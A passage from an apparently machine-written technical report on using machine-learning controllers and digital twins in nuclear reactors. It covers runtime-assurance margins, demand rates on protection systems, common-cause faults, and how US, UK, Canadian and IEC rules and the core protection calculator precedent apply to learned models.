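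Suppose the coolant leaving a reactor must stay below 620 °C and is rising at v = 0.5 °C a second. The total delay d is 4 seconds: 2 for the sensor to respond, 1 for the monitor's next cycle and 1 for the rod drive to reverse. Until then the learned controller keeps withdrawing the rods, so the rate of rise grows by b = 0.02 °C a second every second. Once the fallback inserts the rods, the rate falls by a = 0.05 °C a second every second. The sensor may read e = 2 °C too low. The monitor then needs a margin of

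$$M = vd + \tfrac{1}{2}bd^2 + \frac{(v+bd)^2}{2a} + e$$

$$M = 2 + 0.16 + 3.36 + 2 \approx 7.5\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

so it has to switch at about 612.5 °C. The takeover goes as follows:

1. The surrogate underestimates the rods' effect, so the learned controller withdraws them too far. The coolant reaches 612.5 °C.
2. The monitor's own sensor registers the temperature 2 seconds later. On its next cycle, the monitor calculates that the margin is gone and connects the rod drive to the fallback controller.
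3. The drive reverses. Four seconds have passed, and the coolant is at about 614.7 °C and rising at 0.58 °C a second.
4. The fallback inserts the rods. The temperature stops rising 11.6 seconds later, at about 618 °C. If the sensor was reading 2 °C low, the true peak is 620 °C.
5. The fallback lowers the temperature and holds it there. The learned controller stays disconnected until staff have found the cause, since an automatic return could make the two controllers alternate.

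A monitor set to switch at 618 °C would let the coolant reach about 623.5 °C, even with a perfect sensor. A fixed trigger of 612.5 °C could also fail. If the temperature rose twice as fast, the margin would have to be about 17.8 °C, mainly because the third term grows with the square of the rate. The monitor therefore has to use both the temperature and its rate of change.

The fallback also needs enough control over the plant. If it could slow the rise only half as quickly, the coolant would heat a further 6.7 °C after the rods reversed, instead of 3.4 °C. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires the fallback to have more authority than the controller it replaces, because otherwise it could not undo that controller's actions. Limiting the learned controller's rod speed helps, provided the limit doesn't also slow the fallback.

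The switch itself can cause a disturbance. If a PID controller's accumulated error is out of date when it takes over, its first command may be badly wrong. Engineers can prevent this by continually matching the idle controller's output to the actual rod position.

### More demands on the protection system

The protection system may fail when called on, and a poor controller calls on it more often. Engineers describe its reliability by the probability of failure on demand. If demands are independent of failures, then

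$$\text{failures per year} = \text{demands per year} \times \text{probability of failure on demand}$$

The table uses a probability of 0.0001. The last column assumes 100 identical reactors.

| Demands per reactor per year | Failures per reactor per year | Average time between failures, one reactor | Average time between failures, 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
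| 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years | 20 years |

If demands on the protection system rise from one every ten years to five a year, failures become 50 times as frequent, even though the system itself is unchanged. To offset the increase, the owner would have to reduce the system's failure probability to 0.000002, which would be very hard to demonstrate. A failed trip does not always lead to an accident, since other layers of protection remain, but the plant has then lost the layer the argument depends on.

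Multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability can overstate the increase in failed trips. Suppose the failures come from hidden faults in relays or sensors, and staff test the equipment once a year. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so a failure probability of 0.0001 implies about 0.0002 faults a year. Failed trips cannot be more frequent than the faults that cause them. With five demands at random times each year, there would be about 0.00016 failed trips a year instead of 0.0005, which is still about 16 times the original rate. This limit does not apply to a design fault, because it can defeat protection every time the same kind of event occurs.

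CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe how even an AI system with no control role could lead to more reactor trips. If it wrongly recommended less maintenance on a turbine, the turbine might trip more often, and those trips could trip the reactor. The regulators call it a key principle that protection systems are "not unduly stressed."

Runtime assurance can reduce the number of demands on the protection system. If the learned controller would cause five demands a year, a monitor and fallback that prevented 98% of them would bring the rate back to 0.1 a year. The protection system would then have to respond to the controller's mistakes only when the monitor failed.

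### Nuclear tests so far

The closest nuclear equivalent of Simplex is the safety check that Beja-Battais and colleagues added to their learned controllers, with the original predictive controller as the fallback. Under familiar demand, the check raised the share of 48-hour runs that stayed within the power-balance limit from 94–97% to 99.8–99.9%.

A year contains about 182 such runs. If every run resembled the familiar tests, the learned controllers would break the limit in roughly 5 to 12 runs a year alone and in about 0.2 to 0.4 with the check. Under the unfamiliar demand, they would break it in more than two runs a year even with the check. Breaking this limit is not the same as causing a trip, so these figures are not demand rates, but they show why a success rate of 98% or 99% per run can be too low.

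The check covers only the next 30 minutes, while xenon changes the core over many hours. It can therefore approve a command that is safe for half an hour but leaves the reactor in a state where no later command can keep it safe. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to calculate a set of states from which the controller could always continue safely, and they judged this too difficult for such a complex system.

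Their fallback is also more complex than the simple controller in Simplex. It has to solve a difficult optimisation problem, which can take up to a minute, the full length of a control step. The researchers expect it to be even slower on the computers a plant would use.

Another test used 500 demand patterns that the original controller could not follow without breaking the limit. The learned controllers exceeded the limit by 20% to 44% more than the original did. Adding the check removed this difference, but the simulated reactor still broke the limit. A fallback cannot protect the plant from a request that no controller could meet within the limit, so something has to refuse the request earlier.

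*GURU* (2026) extends Simplex to a hierarchy of learned agents, including a controller for a simulated microreactor. A rules engine switches between the agents and a validated backup algorithm.

All of these results come from simulation. In *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)*, Agarwal (2026) proposes tests that would be more informative because they would take place at PUR-1. The scenarios include a drifting sensor, false data, a lost connection, and false data combined with a lost connection. In the last scenario, reactivity changes unexpectedly, and the system has to detect the change and bring the reactor back to normal. By March 2026, the team had moved the auxiliary rod remotely and completed two-way communication, but still described these scenarios as proposals.

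### Harm inside the trip limits

A protection system acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, so a learned controller can do expensive, and perhaps dangerous, damage without triggering it.

Wear is the clearest example. In the salt-cooled reactor study, the pumps wore faster while power was changing, even during permitted changes. Power changes also strain the fuel, because its pellets expand when power rises and can press against the metal cladding. If a part is designed for 12,000 power cycles over 60 years, a controller that follows the grid through four cycles a day would use them up in about eight years without a trip.

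The controller can also weaken the scram without altering the protection system. A rod that is already deep in the core has less distance to fall, so it removes less reactivity when it drops. A learned controller could keep the rods too far in and hold power steady by diluting the boron in the coolant. Power would look normal, but the scram would be less effective. Operators of large pressurised-water plants therefore follow limits on how far the rods may be inserted at each power level. A separate device should enforce those limits on any learned controller.

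Trip settings are also based on an assumed range of starting conditions. Analysts calculate whether the fuel survives an accident that begins with the core within permitted limits, including limits on the balance of power between top and bottom. If a controller gradually takes the core outside that range, total power may still be below the trip setting, but a later accident could damage the fuel before the trip takes effect.

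Protection therefore doesn't cover every hazard the controller can cause. Owners can cover much of the remainder by monitoring quantities that change slowly, such as accumulated power cycles, rod insertion and power balance, and by taking the learned controller out of service when one of them leaves its agreed range. These checks don't have to be fast, so people can review them.

### Shared sensors and shared models

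Separate cabinets and cables do not make two systems independent if they use the same false reading. Suppose a learned controller causes five demands a year, and one in 100 of them comes from a false reading that the protection system also uses. Several channels vote on each trip, so assume that protection fails in only one in ten of those cases. The failure rate is then

$$5 \times (0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.0001) \approx 0.0055 \text{ per year}$$

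or 11 times the rate without the shared reading. A rare shared fault can therefore matter more than all the independent ones.

Extra copies of the same software add little protection. *GURU* cites operating experience in which the main common-cause concern for digital control equipment was software faults shared by every identical copy, and design diversity was the established defence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies similar reasoning to learned components and favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors. For example, a temperature limit based on a thermocouple would be a better check on a neutron-based twin than a second neural network trained on the same data.

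Shared models are harder to notice. A monitor may run on its own computer with its own sensors and still use the twin's surrogate to predict whether a command is safe. The salt-cooled reactor's governor relied on the surrogate in this way, which is why it approved a target that broke a temperature limit. The researchers also considered the surrogate's accuracy when they chose the limits. That is sensible for a demonstration, but it means the limits are not based only on the plant's needs.

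The trip limits can share an error with the twin. If engineers train the surrogate on output from the same high-fidelity code that analysts used to set the limits, a mistake in that code could cause the controller to act on wrong predictions and also leave a limit too high. Analysts can protect against this with pessimistic margins and measurements from the real plant. An owner who later reduces those margins because the twin seems accurate removes part of that protection.

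### Reactors that limit the damage themselves

Supporters of advanced reactors answer many of these objections by arguing that in an inherently safe design, physics limits the damage whatever the controller does. UNM-ISNPS's *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026), from the University of New Mexico, calls the VSLLIM design "walk-away safe". In the salt-cooled reactor design, the fuel pebbles can withstand temperatures well above normal operating levels, and the salt stays near atmospheric pressure, so a leak would be less violent than in a pressurised-water plant.

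Temperature feedback is a large part of this protection. If a controller wrongly added reactivity, the fuel would heat up until the feedback cancelled the addition, and power would stop rising without any action by software or staff. This safeguard is powerful because it shares no sensors, code or cables with the twin.

How well temperature feedback protects the reactor depends on how much reactivity the controller can add. With the fuel coefficient in *Dynamic Modeling and Load-Following Control of Small Modular Reactors*, the fuel would have to heat up by about 278 °C to offset a reactivity error of 0.006, ignoring the coolant's contribution. Some fuels tolerate that heating much better than others. Feedback can also raise power if a controller speeds up a pump and overcools the core, because the cooling increases reactivity. Designers therefore still need to limit the controller's access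 to rods and pumps.

Many advanced designs also use natural circulation instead of pumps to remove the heat that remains after a shutdown. Developers still need evidence that this passive cooling works. According to the Department of Energy's *More than a Decade of Data*, Argonne National Laboratory has completed a 14-year series of experiments that developers can use to check their cooling calculations. Each developer must still show that the results apply to its own design.

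Inherent safety protects much less against wear. At its lowest power of 1 megawatt, VSLLIM is meant to run for 92 years on one load of fuel. A controller that made many unnecessary adjustments could wear out pumps or rod drives over that time, and the feedback that prevents overheating would not prevent this.

A reactor that largely regulates itself also has less need for a learned controller. Agarwal reports a survey that drew 47 responses from reactor developers, equipment makers, universities and others. Only 21% considered AI necessary for autonomous operation. The ACORN team concluded that it should promote its controller mainly on cost and efficiency. An owner would have to weigh those savings against the cost of any extra wear and trips.

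## What regulators and standards require now

Nuclear regulators wrote their rules for equipment that engineers can describe completely, such as relays, valves and conventional software. As of early October 2026, no regulator in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada appears to have issued requirements specifically for machine learning in reactor control. An owner who wants to install a machine-learning twin must therefore meet the general rules, whose strictness depends mainly on what the plant relies on the twin to do.

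### Safety classes

IEC 61226, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sorts a plant's functions by their importance to safety. Category A functions, such as a scram, have the main role in keeping an accident from causing unacceptable harm. Category B functions support them, and Category C functions, which include many monitoring and alarm functions, help less directly.

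Equipment then falls into class 1, 2 or 3 according to the most important function it performs. If one computer both forecast fuel use and triggered scrams, all its software would have to meet the class 1 rules unless the designers could show that the two parts could not interfere with each other. This is a strong reason to keep a twin off any computer that performs a Category A function.

US rules use the same principle. The first design criterion in *10 CFR 50 App A* calls for quality standards "commensurate with the importance of the safety functions to be performed." Traditionally, the main division was between safety-related equipment and everything else. Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rule for commercial reactors, defines three classes (eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026). Safety-related equipment is whatever the owner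 relies on to show that the plant meets the rule's main safety criteria. The middle class covers other equipment that the owner relies on for adequate defence in depth or for a function that strongly affects risk, and the third class covers the rest.

The class determines how much quality assurance the equipment needs. According to eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* (2026), safety-related equipment must meet the applicable parts of the NRC's full quality-assurance rules. Equipment in the middle class may have to meet selected parts, depending on its performance, reliability and uncertainty. The NRC has not published a classification of any learned twin, but the definitions suggest the following results.

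| Use of the twin | Probable class under Part 53 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a cheaper power schedule | Non-safety-significant | A bad schedule costs money, but the plant stays safe |
| Replacing a faulty controller's commands before the plant reaches a trip limit | Non-safety-related but safety-significant, if the owner relies on it to limit demands on the protection system | It is one of the layers of defence |
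| Estimating fuel temperature and triggering a scram | Safety-related | The accident analysis relies on the scram |
| Justifying operation closer to a limit | Possibly safety-related | The accident analysis may rely on the estimate |

A low class makes approval easier, but the owner then gets no credit for the twin in the analysis of the accidents that set a plant's design. Part 53 lets analysts count only on safety-related equipment and certain human actions in that analysis, which excludes a twin in either of the lower classes.

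Classes based on reliance can miss the risk from a controller, which can do harm even if nobody relies on it for safety. Other rules cover part of this gap. Part 53 requires the owner's risk assessment to identify events that challenge the control and safety systems. For older types of licence, another NRC design criterion requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental rod withdrawal.

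"Single malfunction" is harder to apply when one learned controller commands several kinds of equipment. Analysts traditionally consider a group of control rods withdrawing by mistake, but one error in a neural network could withdraw the rods, speed up a pump and dilute the boron at the same time. A careful analyst would treat this combination as one malfunction, and the resulting accident could be worse than any in the plant's existing safety report.

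### What the software standards expect

IEC 61513 covers the whole instrumentation and control system, from the division of functions among computers to later modifications. For software, the list of standards that CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC compiled gives IEC 60880 for Category A functions and IEC 62138 for Categories B and C. IEEE 7-4.3.2 is the main US standard for computers in safety systems.

Under IEC 60880, developers should work in stages, writing down what the software must do, designing it, coding it, combining it with the hardware and testing the finished system. People who did not do the work check each stage against the one before. A reviewer should be able to trace any piece of code back to a written requirement, and any requirement forward to a test. The standard also favours simple programs that repeat a fixed cycle and reserve their memory in advance, because engineers can then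 calculate the longest time a cycle could take. IEC 62138 follows the same pattern but has less strict requirements, especially for class 3.

A trained neural network with fixed weights can satisfy the rules on predictable behaviour quite easily. PUR-1's flux network does the same calculations for every set of rod heights, so its running time hardly varies. Other parts of a twin can be less predictable. An optimiser may repeat its calculation until the answer stops improving, and the predictive controller that Beja-Battais and colleagues used as a fallback sometimes took a minute.

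Traceability is much harder for a neural network. Developers can trace each line of the program that runs the network to a requirement, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no individual weight corresponds to anything in the specification. The usual measures of test coverage also lose most of their value. Testers of a conventional program count how many of its branches they have run, but a simple network has almost no branches, so a single test can run every line and reveal very little about how the network will respond to a different input.

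CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that existing requirements for software tools could be a starting point for AI. These requirements are harder to apply to software that trains a model than to a typical tool such as a compiler. A compiler translates code into machine instructions, which a reviewer can compare with the original code. Training software produces weights from examples, and many different sets of weights can fit the same examples about equally well, so the reviewer has no single correct result to compare them with.

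The table separates a model whose weights stay fixed from one that keeps learning while the plant runs.

| Expectation | Fixed weights | Continued learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | Usually met | Not met, because the model changes between runs |
| The software finishes within a known time | Met for a simple network, but harder with an optimiser | Depends on whether learning shares the same computer |
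| Reviewers can trace the software to its requirements | Met for the code but not for the weights | Not met for the weights, which also keep changing |
| Independent staff verify the finished software | Possible, though they must rely heavily on tests | No finished version exists to verify |
| Staff assess each change before use | Met if they treat retraining as a change | Not met |

Under these standards, the most realistic starting point for a learned component is as a class 3 adviser. For class 1, an owner would have to persuade the regulator to accept other evidence instead of full traceability. A class 1 model that keeps learning seems incompatible with IEC 60880 as it stands.

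### US rules on independence and plant changes

The NRC's design criteria for water-cooled power plants limit the connections between control and protection systems. If a control component or a channel shared by both systems fails, the remaining protection equipment must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. The IEEE 603 standard, which NRC regulations adopt for safety systems, adds requirements for physical, electrical and functional independence.

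A data diode like PUR-1's makes these rules much easier to meet. The rules offer less protection against a fault that affects every channel in the same way, such as all the neutron detectors drifting together.

Owners also need to know whether they can install the twin without asking the NRC first. Section 50.59, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists as "Changes, tests, and experiments", governs this decision at existing plants. The owner compares the change with the plant's safety report and needs a licence amendment if any of eight conditions applies. Five are especially relevant to a twin:

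1. The change makes an accident more than minimally more frequent.
2. The change makes equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction.
3. The change could cause a new type of accident.
4. The change could cause a malfunction with a different result from those in the safety report.
5. The change departs from a method of calculation that the safety report uses to establish the plant's limits.

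NRC-endorsed industry guidance generally treats a 10% increase in an accident's frequency, or a doubling of a malfunction's likelihood, as the limit of a "minimal" increase. A controller that raised demands on the protection system from one every ten years to five a year would far exceed that limit if those demands were events in the safety report.

An owner can seldom calculate such a number for a learned controller in advance, but the NRC accepts qualitative arguments for some digital upgrades, based on the equipment's design, the quality of its development and its operating history. A learned controller has almost no operating history in power reactors, so its owner would have to rely mainly on design features that limit the harm. A weak actuator like PUR-1's is a good example, because the safety report may already cover the effects of even its worst movement.

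If a plant retrained its surrogate every month, staff would have to assess twelve changes a year. They could reduce this work by getting approval for a retraining procedure with fixed tests and limits that keep each new version within a change reviewers have already accepted. The US Food and Drug Administration uses a similar approach for some AI software in medical devices, but the NRC does not appear to have approved such a procedure for reactor control.

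### Licensed operators and training simulators

US law requires a licensed person to operate a reactor's controls. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026) defines "controls" as apparatus whose manipulation directly affects reactivity or power. The rule restricts who may operate the controls but does not forbid automatic control. Ordinary automatic controllers have moved control rods for decades and are legally part of the plant's equipment.

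Part 53 leaves considerable room for automation. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) permits load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. An operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with stricter trip settings than usual must be able to refuse unsafe demands immediately. Beja-Battais and colleagues showed why refusal matters by testing demand patterns that their original controller could not follow without breaking a limit.

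The wording seems to let a learned twin be the automated system that refuses demands. It requires only one of the three safeguards, and it does not require the system that refuses demands to be separate from the one that follows them. If one twin did both jobs, an error that made a demand look achievable could also keep the twin from refusing it. An owner who took the independence argument seriously would use the stricter trip settings or a separate program, even if the minimum requirement allowed less.

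The plant must also let licensed operators start a shutdown immediately from wherever they work. If they run several small reactors from a distant control centre, the shutdown command could depend on a cloud connection like the one in the July 2026 trial only if that connection were reliable enough. Applicants must explain which safety functions they assign to people, automation and the plant's natural behaviour. Part 53 applies only to commercial plants, so it does not cover research reactors such as PUR-1.

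The rules for training simulators are more specific. The older operator-licensing rule (eCFR) describes a plant-referenced simulator as one that models the systems operators use in the control room and lets them follow the plant's own procedures. For plants that need little operator action in an accident, Part 53 requires the simulator's physics models to match the most recent fuel load once the plant has been fuelled. The owner must test the simulator throughout its life, keep each result for four years, and promptly correct discrepancies or justify leaving them.

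Part 53 lists requirements for simulators but appears to have no equivalent list for a model that advises operators during live operation. A twin that models an outdated fuel load could therefore face less explicit rules than a simulator with the same fault, even though its advice could affect a real reactor within seconds. The simulator rules would be a sensible minimum for such a twin, but they cover neither late data nor the effects of feedback.

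### The British approach

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for two kinds of evidence when safety depends heavily on software. The first is production excellence, which means the developers must have followed accepted standards, applied good quality assurance and tested the software thoroughly. The second is independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the development team examine the finished software and its tests.

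Both parts matter because a good process can still produce a bad program, and tests of a finished program can miss faults that a good process would have prevented. If the developers' work has weaknesses, the owner must add measures that address those specific weaknesses, and cannot rely on good general test results instead.

The independent part suits learned models fairly well. An outside team can examine the final weights as they will run in the plant and test them on data the developers never saw. It can also build a second model by a different method and study where their outputs differ. The production part is much harder to satisfy because the nuclear industry has no agreed standard for choosing training data or deciding when training is complete. Developers and inspectors may therefore reasonably disagree about what excellence requires.

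British regulators also treat offline codes separately. ONR's *Validation of computer codes and calculation methods* advises inspectors on codes that support a plant's safety analysis. The guide covers surrogates used in that analysis, but a surrogate running in a safety system also has to satisfy the software rules. Passing a review under the guide would therefore meet only some of the requirements for a live twin.

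An earlier edition of IEC 61226 suggested that about one failure in 10,000 demands may be the best reliability anyone should claim for a single system containing software, even with the highest-quality development. This limit allows for design faults that neither analysis nor testing has found. A regulator seems unlikely to accept a stronger claim for a neural network than for conventional software.

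### The core protection calculators

Some nuclear plants have run a live reactor model in their protection systems for almost fifty years. In 1978 the NRC licensed Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, a pressurised-water plant that Combustion Engineering had designed with digital core protection calculators. Later Combustion Engineering plants and several South Korean reactors use the same approach.

The calculators estimate two quantities that no sensor measures directly. One is the highest heat output per length of fuel rod, which determines whether the fuel could melt. The other is the margin before a film of steam covers part of a rod and stops the water from cooling it properly. Engineers express this margin as a ratio:

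$$\text{DNBR} = \frac{\text{heat flux at which the steam film would form}}{\text{actual heat flux at that point}}$$

DNBR stands for "departure from nucleate boiling ratio". Where the DNBR is 1.3, the heat flux could rise by 30% before a vapor film formed, if other conditions stayed the same.

Each of four protection channels has its own calculator, which reads coolant temperatures, pressure, pump speeds, rod positions and the signals from neutron detectors at three heights outside the core. A simplified physics model then calculates the lowest departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) and the highest local heat output. If either crosses its limit, the channel sends a trip signal, and signals from two channels are normally enough to scram the reactor.

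Simplified physics made the calculations fast enough for 1970s computers but introduced errors. Combustion Engineering measured the live model's errors against more detailed design codes, then combined them with errors from the sensors and other sources. The engineers adjusted the results so that, with 95% probability and 95% confidence, the true margin would be at least as large as the calculated one, which is a much stronger assurance than a low average error.

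PUR-1's flux surrogate shows how expensive such a requirement can be. Its results differed from the gold-foil measurements by 17.81% on average. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation σ would be 17.81% divided by 0.798, or about 22.3%. The estimate would then fall more than 36.7% below the true value in 5% of cases, since

$$1.645 \times 22.3\% \approx 36.7\%$$

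With that error, the reactor would have to trip when the estimated flux reached 63% of the limit to keep the true flux below the limit 95% of the time. This would hardly matter at PUR-1 because its margins are so large. A power plant could lose over a third of its output, so its owner would need a far more accurate surrogate.

The designers handled timing by having the calculators run on a fixed schedule, with quick corrections several times a second and the full calculation about every two seconds. The accident analysis includes the resulting delays, along with those of the sensors and the rod drop. A neural network could fit naturally into this schedule because its running time is almost constant.

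Changes to the software follow a set procedure. Engineers first test the changed modules separately. They then run the complete software on the type of computer the plant uses and compare its results, including those for changing plant conditions, with results from a separate simulation program. Plant staff can adjust a few constants, within limits, to match the calculators to measurements. Any other change must go through the full procedure.

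Replacing equipment can require a full NRC review even when its purpose stays the same. Entergy applied in 2020 to install newer calculators with the same purpose at Waterford 3 in Louisiana. Reviewers had to examine the new system's design and development, and the NRC approved the change in 2021.

Some parts of this precedent carry over well to learned models. A surrogate can have an error bound against a high-fidelity code, a fixed running time and a controlled procedure for changes. State estimation could also work much like the adjustable constants, with a Kalman filter adjusting a few coefficients within approved limits and leaving the rest of the surrogate unchanged. The filter would make these adjustments automatically, however, while plant staff set the calculators' constants deliberately.

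The calculators' most useful feature to copy may be that they call for a trip when certain inputs or intermediate results leave the range in which the simplified model is valid. A learned protection function could do the same when checked values leave its own valid range. This would give it a definite, safe response in that case, but would not catch a change in the plant that leaves every checked value within range.

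Other parts apply poorly to neural networks. Engineers can read the calculators' equations and explain why an approximation makes the estimated margin too low. They also know from physics how the result should change when pressure falls or a rod drops. A neural network may follow the same trends in every test and still behave differently between the tested points. Comparing the final program with a separate copy of the same network would confirm that programmers had installed it correctly, but not that the network's results were right.

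The calculators are therefore a strong precedent for using a live model in protection, but a much weaker one for using a learned model. They also only determine when to shut down the reactor, rather than choosing among many possible actions, so they cannot pick an action because the model wrongly predicts a good result, as an optimising controller can.

Combustion Engineering plants also have a less critical live model, the core operating limit supervisory system, which runs on the plant computer and warns operators when the core has too little margin. If the system is out of service, the operators have to keep larger margins. This would be a good rule for a learned twin whose estimates let a plant run at higher power. The plant would give up the extra power when the twin became unavailable or entered unfamiliar conditions. Other manufacturers supply similar core-monitoring systems based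 on physics models and measurements.

### What regulators have said about AI

The September 2024 joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC is the clearest statement so far on learned controllers, but according to its disclaimer it is neither a requirement nor guidance. FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use*, which describes "potential requirements", is about this paper, not a later one.

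The regulators classify AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how independently the system acts. Region four covers highly autonomous systems whose failure could have serious consequences, such as "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms". In region three, a failure could be equally serious, but people have time to verify the output before using it.

An advisory system can therefore fall into the higher-concern group when operators have little time to check its advice. NAMAC only recommended actions, but in its test an operator had less than a minute to check them. By the regulators' reasoning, such a system belongs closer to region four than the label "adviser" suggests.

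The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They conclude that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. Assurance may instead have to come from the surrounding design, such as conventional equipment that keeps the AI's inputs and outputs within safe limits.

This conclusion supports the case for independent protection but also complicates it, because if nobody can estimate how often the AI will fail, the rate at which it will call on the protection system is also unknown. The owner needs operating data or a deliberately pessimistic assumption to estimate that rate.

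CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC know of no standard written for an AI adviser in the control room. They suggest that the owner collect the existing standards on control rooms, software and safety classes, identify which parts do not fit the AI, and add protection to cover those parts. They also warn that approval by one regulator would not bind the others, although they intend to harmonise their approaches as far as they can.

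The International Atomic Energy Agency published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (NR-T-1.26) in September 2025. It covers AI from design to maintenance and discusses risk assessment, explainability and a graded approach, in which the amount of scrutiny depends on the risk. The report is based on expert opinion and does not represent a consensus of the agency's member states. The agency's safety standards remain the reference for safety questions, and an owner cannot satisfy those standards just by citing this report.

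In research for the NRC, Yadav, Eskins and colleagues identified integrated testing and change management as issues for regulators of digital twins, but their work did not approve a twin or set acceptance limits for one. According to NRC workshop slides, the lack of guidance makes it hard for both applicants and reviewers to judge whether an application is complete. The slides recommend early meetings and draft reports, which help but may lead to different expectations for different applicants.

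### The position in late 2026

The NRC says its staff reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides for a report published in October 2024, and found the framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. Nuclear Engineering International describes a similar result for safety-related software, with the guides adequate for AI but additional guidance possibly necessary.

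Calling existing rules "generally sufficient" can overstate how much guidance they give. A rule that requires adequate quality assurance can apply to any technology, including neural networks, without telling the applicant what evidence would be adequate. In February 2025, an NRC official told Nextgov that existing regulations were fairly flexible, but that verifying explainability was "a little more nuanced" (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). The agency was then considering whether to write one central guide on AI, but it does not appear to have issued one for reactor control.

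NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the agency replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The new term refers to the same systems and does not change the requirements for a reactor.

Much of the NRC's current AI work concerns uses other than reactor control. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that in September 2026 officials described a forthcoming strategy that would help inspectors and reviewers find information faster. The closest regulatory exercises concern monitoring. An NRC workshop programme includes a trial safety analysis of machine learning that monitors equipment condition. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that an international group of nuclear experts worked through a hypothetical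 case of AI that monitors a plant in real time. Both exercises could clarify what evidence reviewers want, but neither tests a model that moves a reactor's controls.

No consensus standard yet appears to specify how accurate a reactor surrogate must be for nuclear control, or how to bound its error. In 2024 the three regulators thought it unlikely that nuclear standards specific to AI would be ready in the near future. They list a general standard, ISO/IEC 5338, on how organisations should manage an AI system from design to retirement. It can help an owner organise the work, but it doesn't cover surrogate accuracy or error bounds.

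The largest legal change is Part 53. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the NRC completed the rule in March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports that it took effect on 29 April and that applicants can still choose the older licensing routes.

Part 53 specifies what applicants must demonstrate but gives them more freedom in how they demonstrate it. They can use analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or a combination to show that a safety feature works. The evidence must account for interactions between parts of the plant and the full range of conditions in which the feature must work during the plant's life. Codes used in accident analysis must also be qualified for the conditions in which they are used. Both requirements are consistent with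 the idea of a validity domain, and neither excludes a component merely because it uses machine learning.

Safety-related equipment must follow standards acceptable to the NRC wherever they apply, but none explains how to qualify a neural network, so the first applicant would have to propose its own acceptance criteria and persuade the reviewers that they are strict enough. A twin in a lower safety class would avoid some of this burden, but its owner would still have to control gradual damage to the plant. Part 53 requires programmes to manage ageing and to keep important equipment within its limits for repeated loads, so a twin that used up the plant's permitted power cycles too quickly would become a regulatory problem even if it never caused a reactor trip.

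These rules may soon change again. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed revising its reactor regulations, including parts of Part 53 and its quality-assurance requirements. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh hoped to have a final version ready for the commission's review around the end of 2026 or early 2027. An owner planning a learned twin now would have to check whether the final rule changes the quality assurance expected for the twin's class.

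## What evidence would justify trust

Without a standard, an owner who wants to use a neural network for reactor control has to construct the argument as well as collect the evidence. The usual format is an assurance case, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. Its single top claim depends on narrower claims, and the narrowest depend directly on tests, measurements or proofs.

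The top claim has to name a function, a plant and a validity domain. Suppose an owner wants a learned twin to set the reference temperature for a power reactor's ordinary controller. The claim might be that the twin is safe enough to do this at one plant, with its present fuel, between 50% and 100% power. That is true only if six narrower claims are true:

1. The high-fidelity code predicts this reactor's behaviour to within a stated error.
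2. The surrogate stays within a stated error of the code throughout the validity domain.
3. The control loop remains stable with the largest of those errors and the longest delay, on the plant's own equipment.
4. The software detects when the plant leaves the validity domain and hands over to a simpler controller in time.
5. The protection system can handle the worst reference temperature the twin could send.
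6. All of this remains true as the plant and the twin change.

Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another. For example, a surrogate that copies its code perfectly is of little use if the code is wrong. Doubts about the claims also add up, so even if the owner had 95% confidence in each claim, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 30%.

### Checking the parent code against experiments

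Analysts validate a code by comparing its predictions with measurements. The measurements contain errors, and so do the inputs that the analysts give the code. If the sources of error are independent, the uncertainty of the comparison is

$$u = \sqrt{u_{\text{measurement}}^2 + u_{\text{inputs}}^2 + u_{\text{numerical}}^2}$$

Suppose the code predicts a fuel temperature 10 °C below the measured one, and the three uncertainties are 6, 5 and 2 °C. Then u is about 8 °C. With an allowance of two standard deviations, the prediction could be as much as 26 °C too low. An owner who allowed only for the observed 10 °C would keep too small a margin.

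A successful comparison with an experiment shows that the code works under the conditions of that experiment. PUR-1's gold foils measured the neutron flux around the edge of the core during steady operation, so those measurements are weak evidence about a fast transient. Test rigs with electric heaters can reproduce a failing pump, but not the way hotter fuel changes the chain reaction. A new reactor design has no operating records, so its first owner would have to start with wide margins and narrow them as the plant produces measurements.

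The IAEA describes software qualification as a documented process, usually defined in advance, that includes validation against "real world" data. Defining it in advance matters because engineers can otherwise adjust a code until it matches measurements they already have. The most convincing test is one in which analysts submit their prediction before they see the result.

### Bounding the surrogate's error

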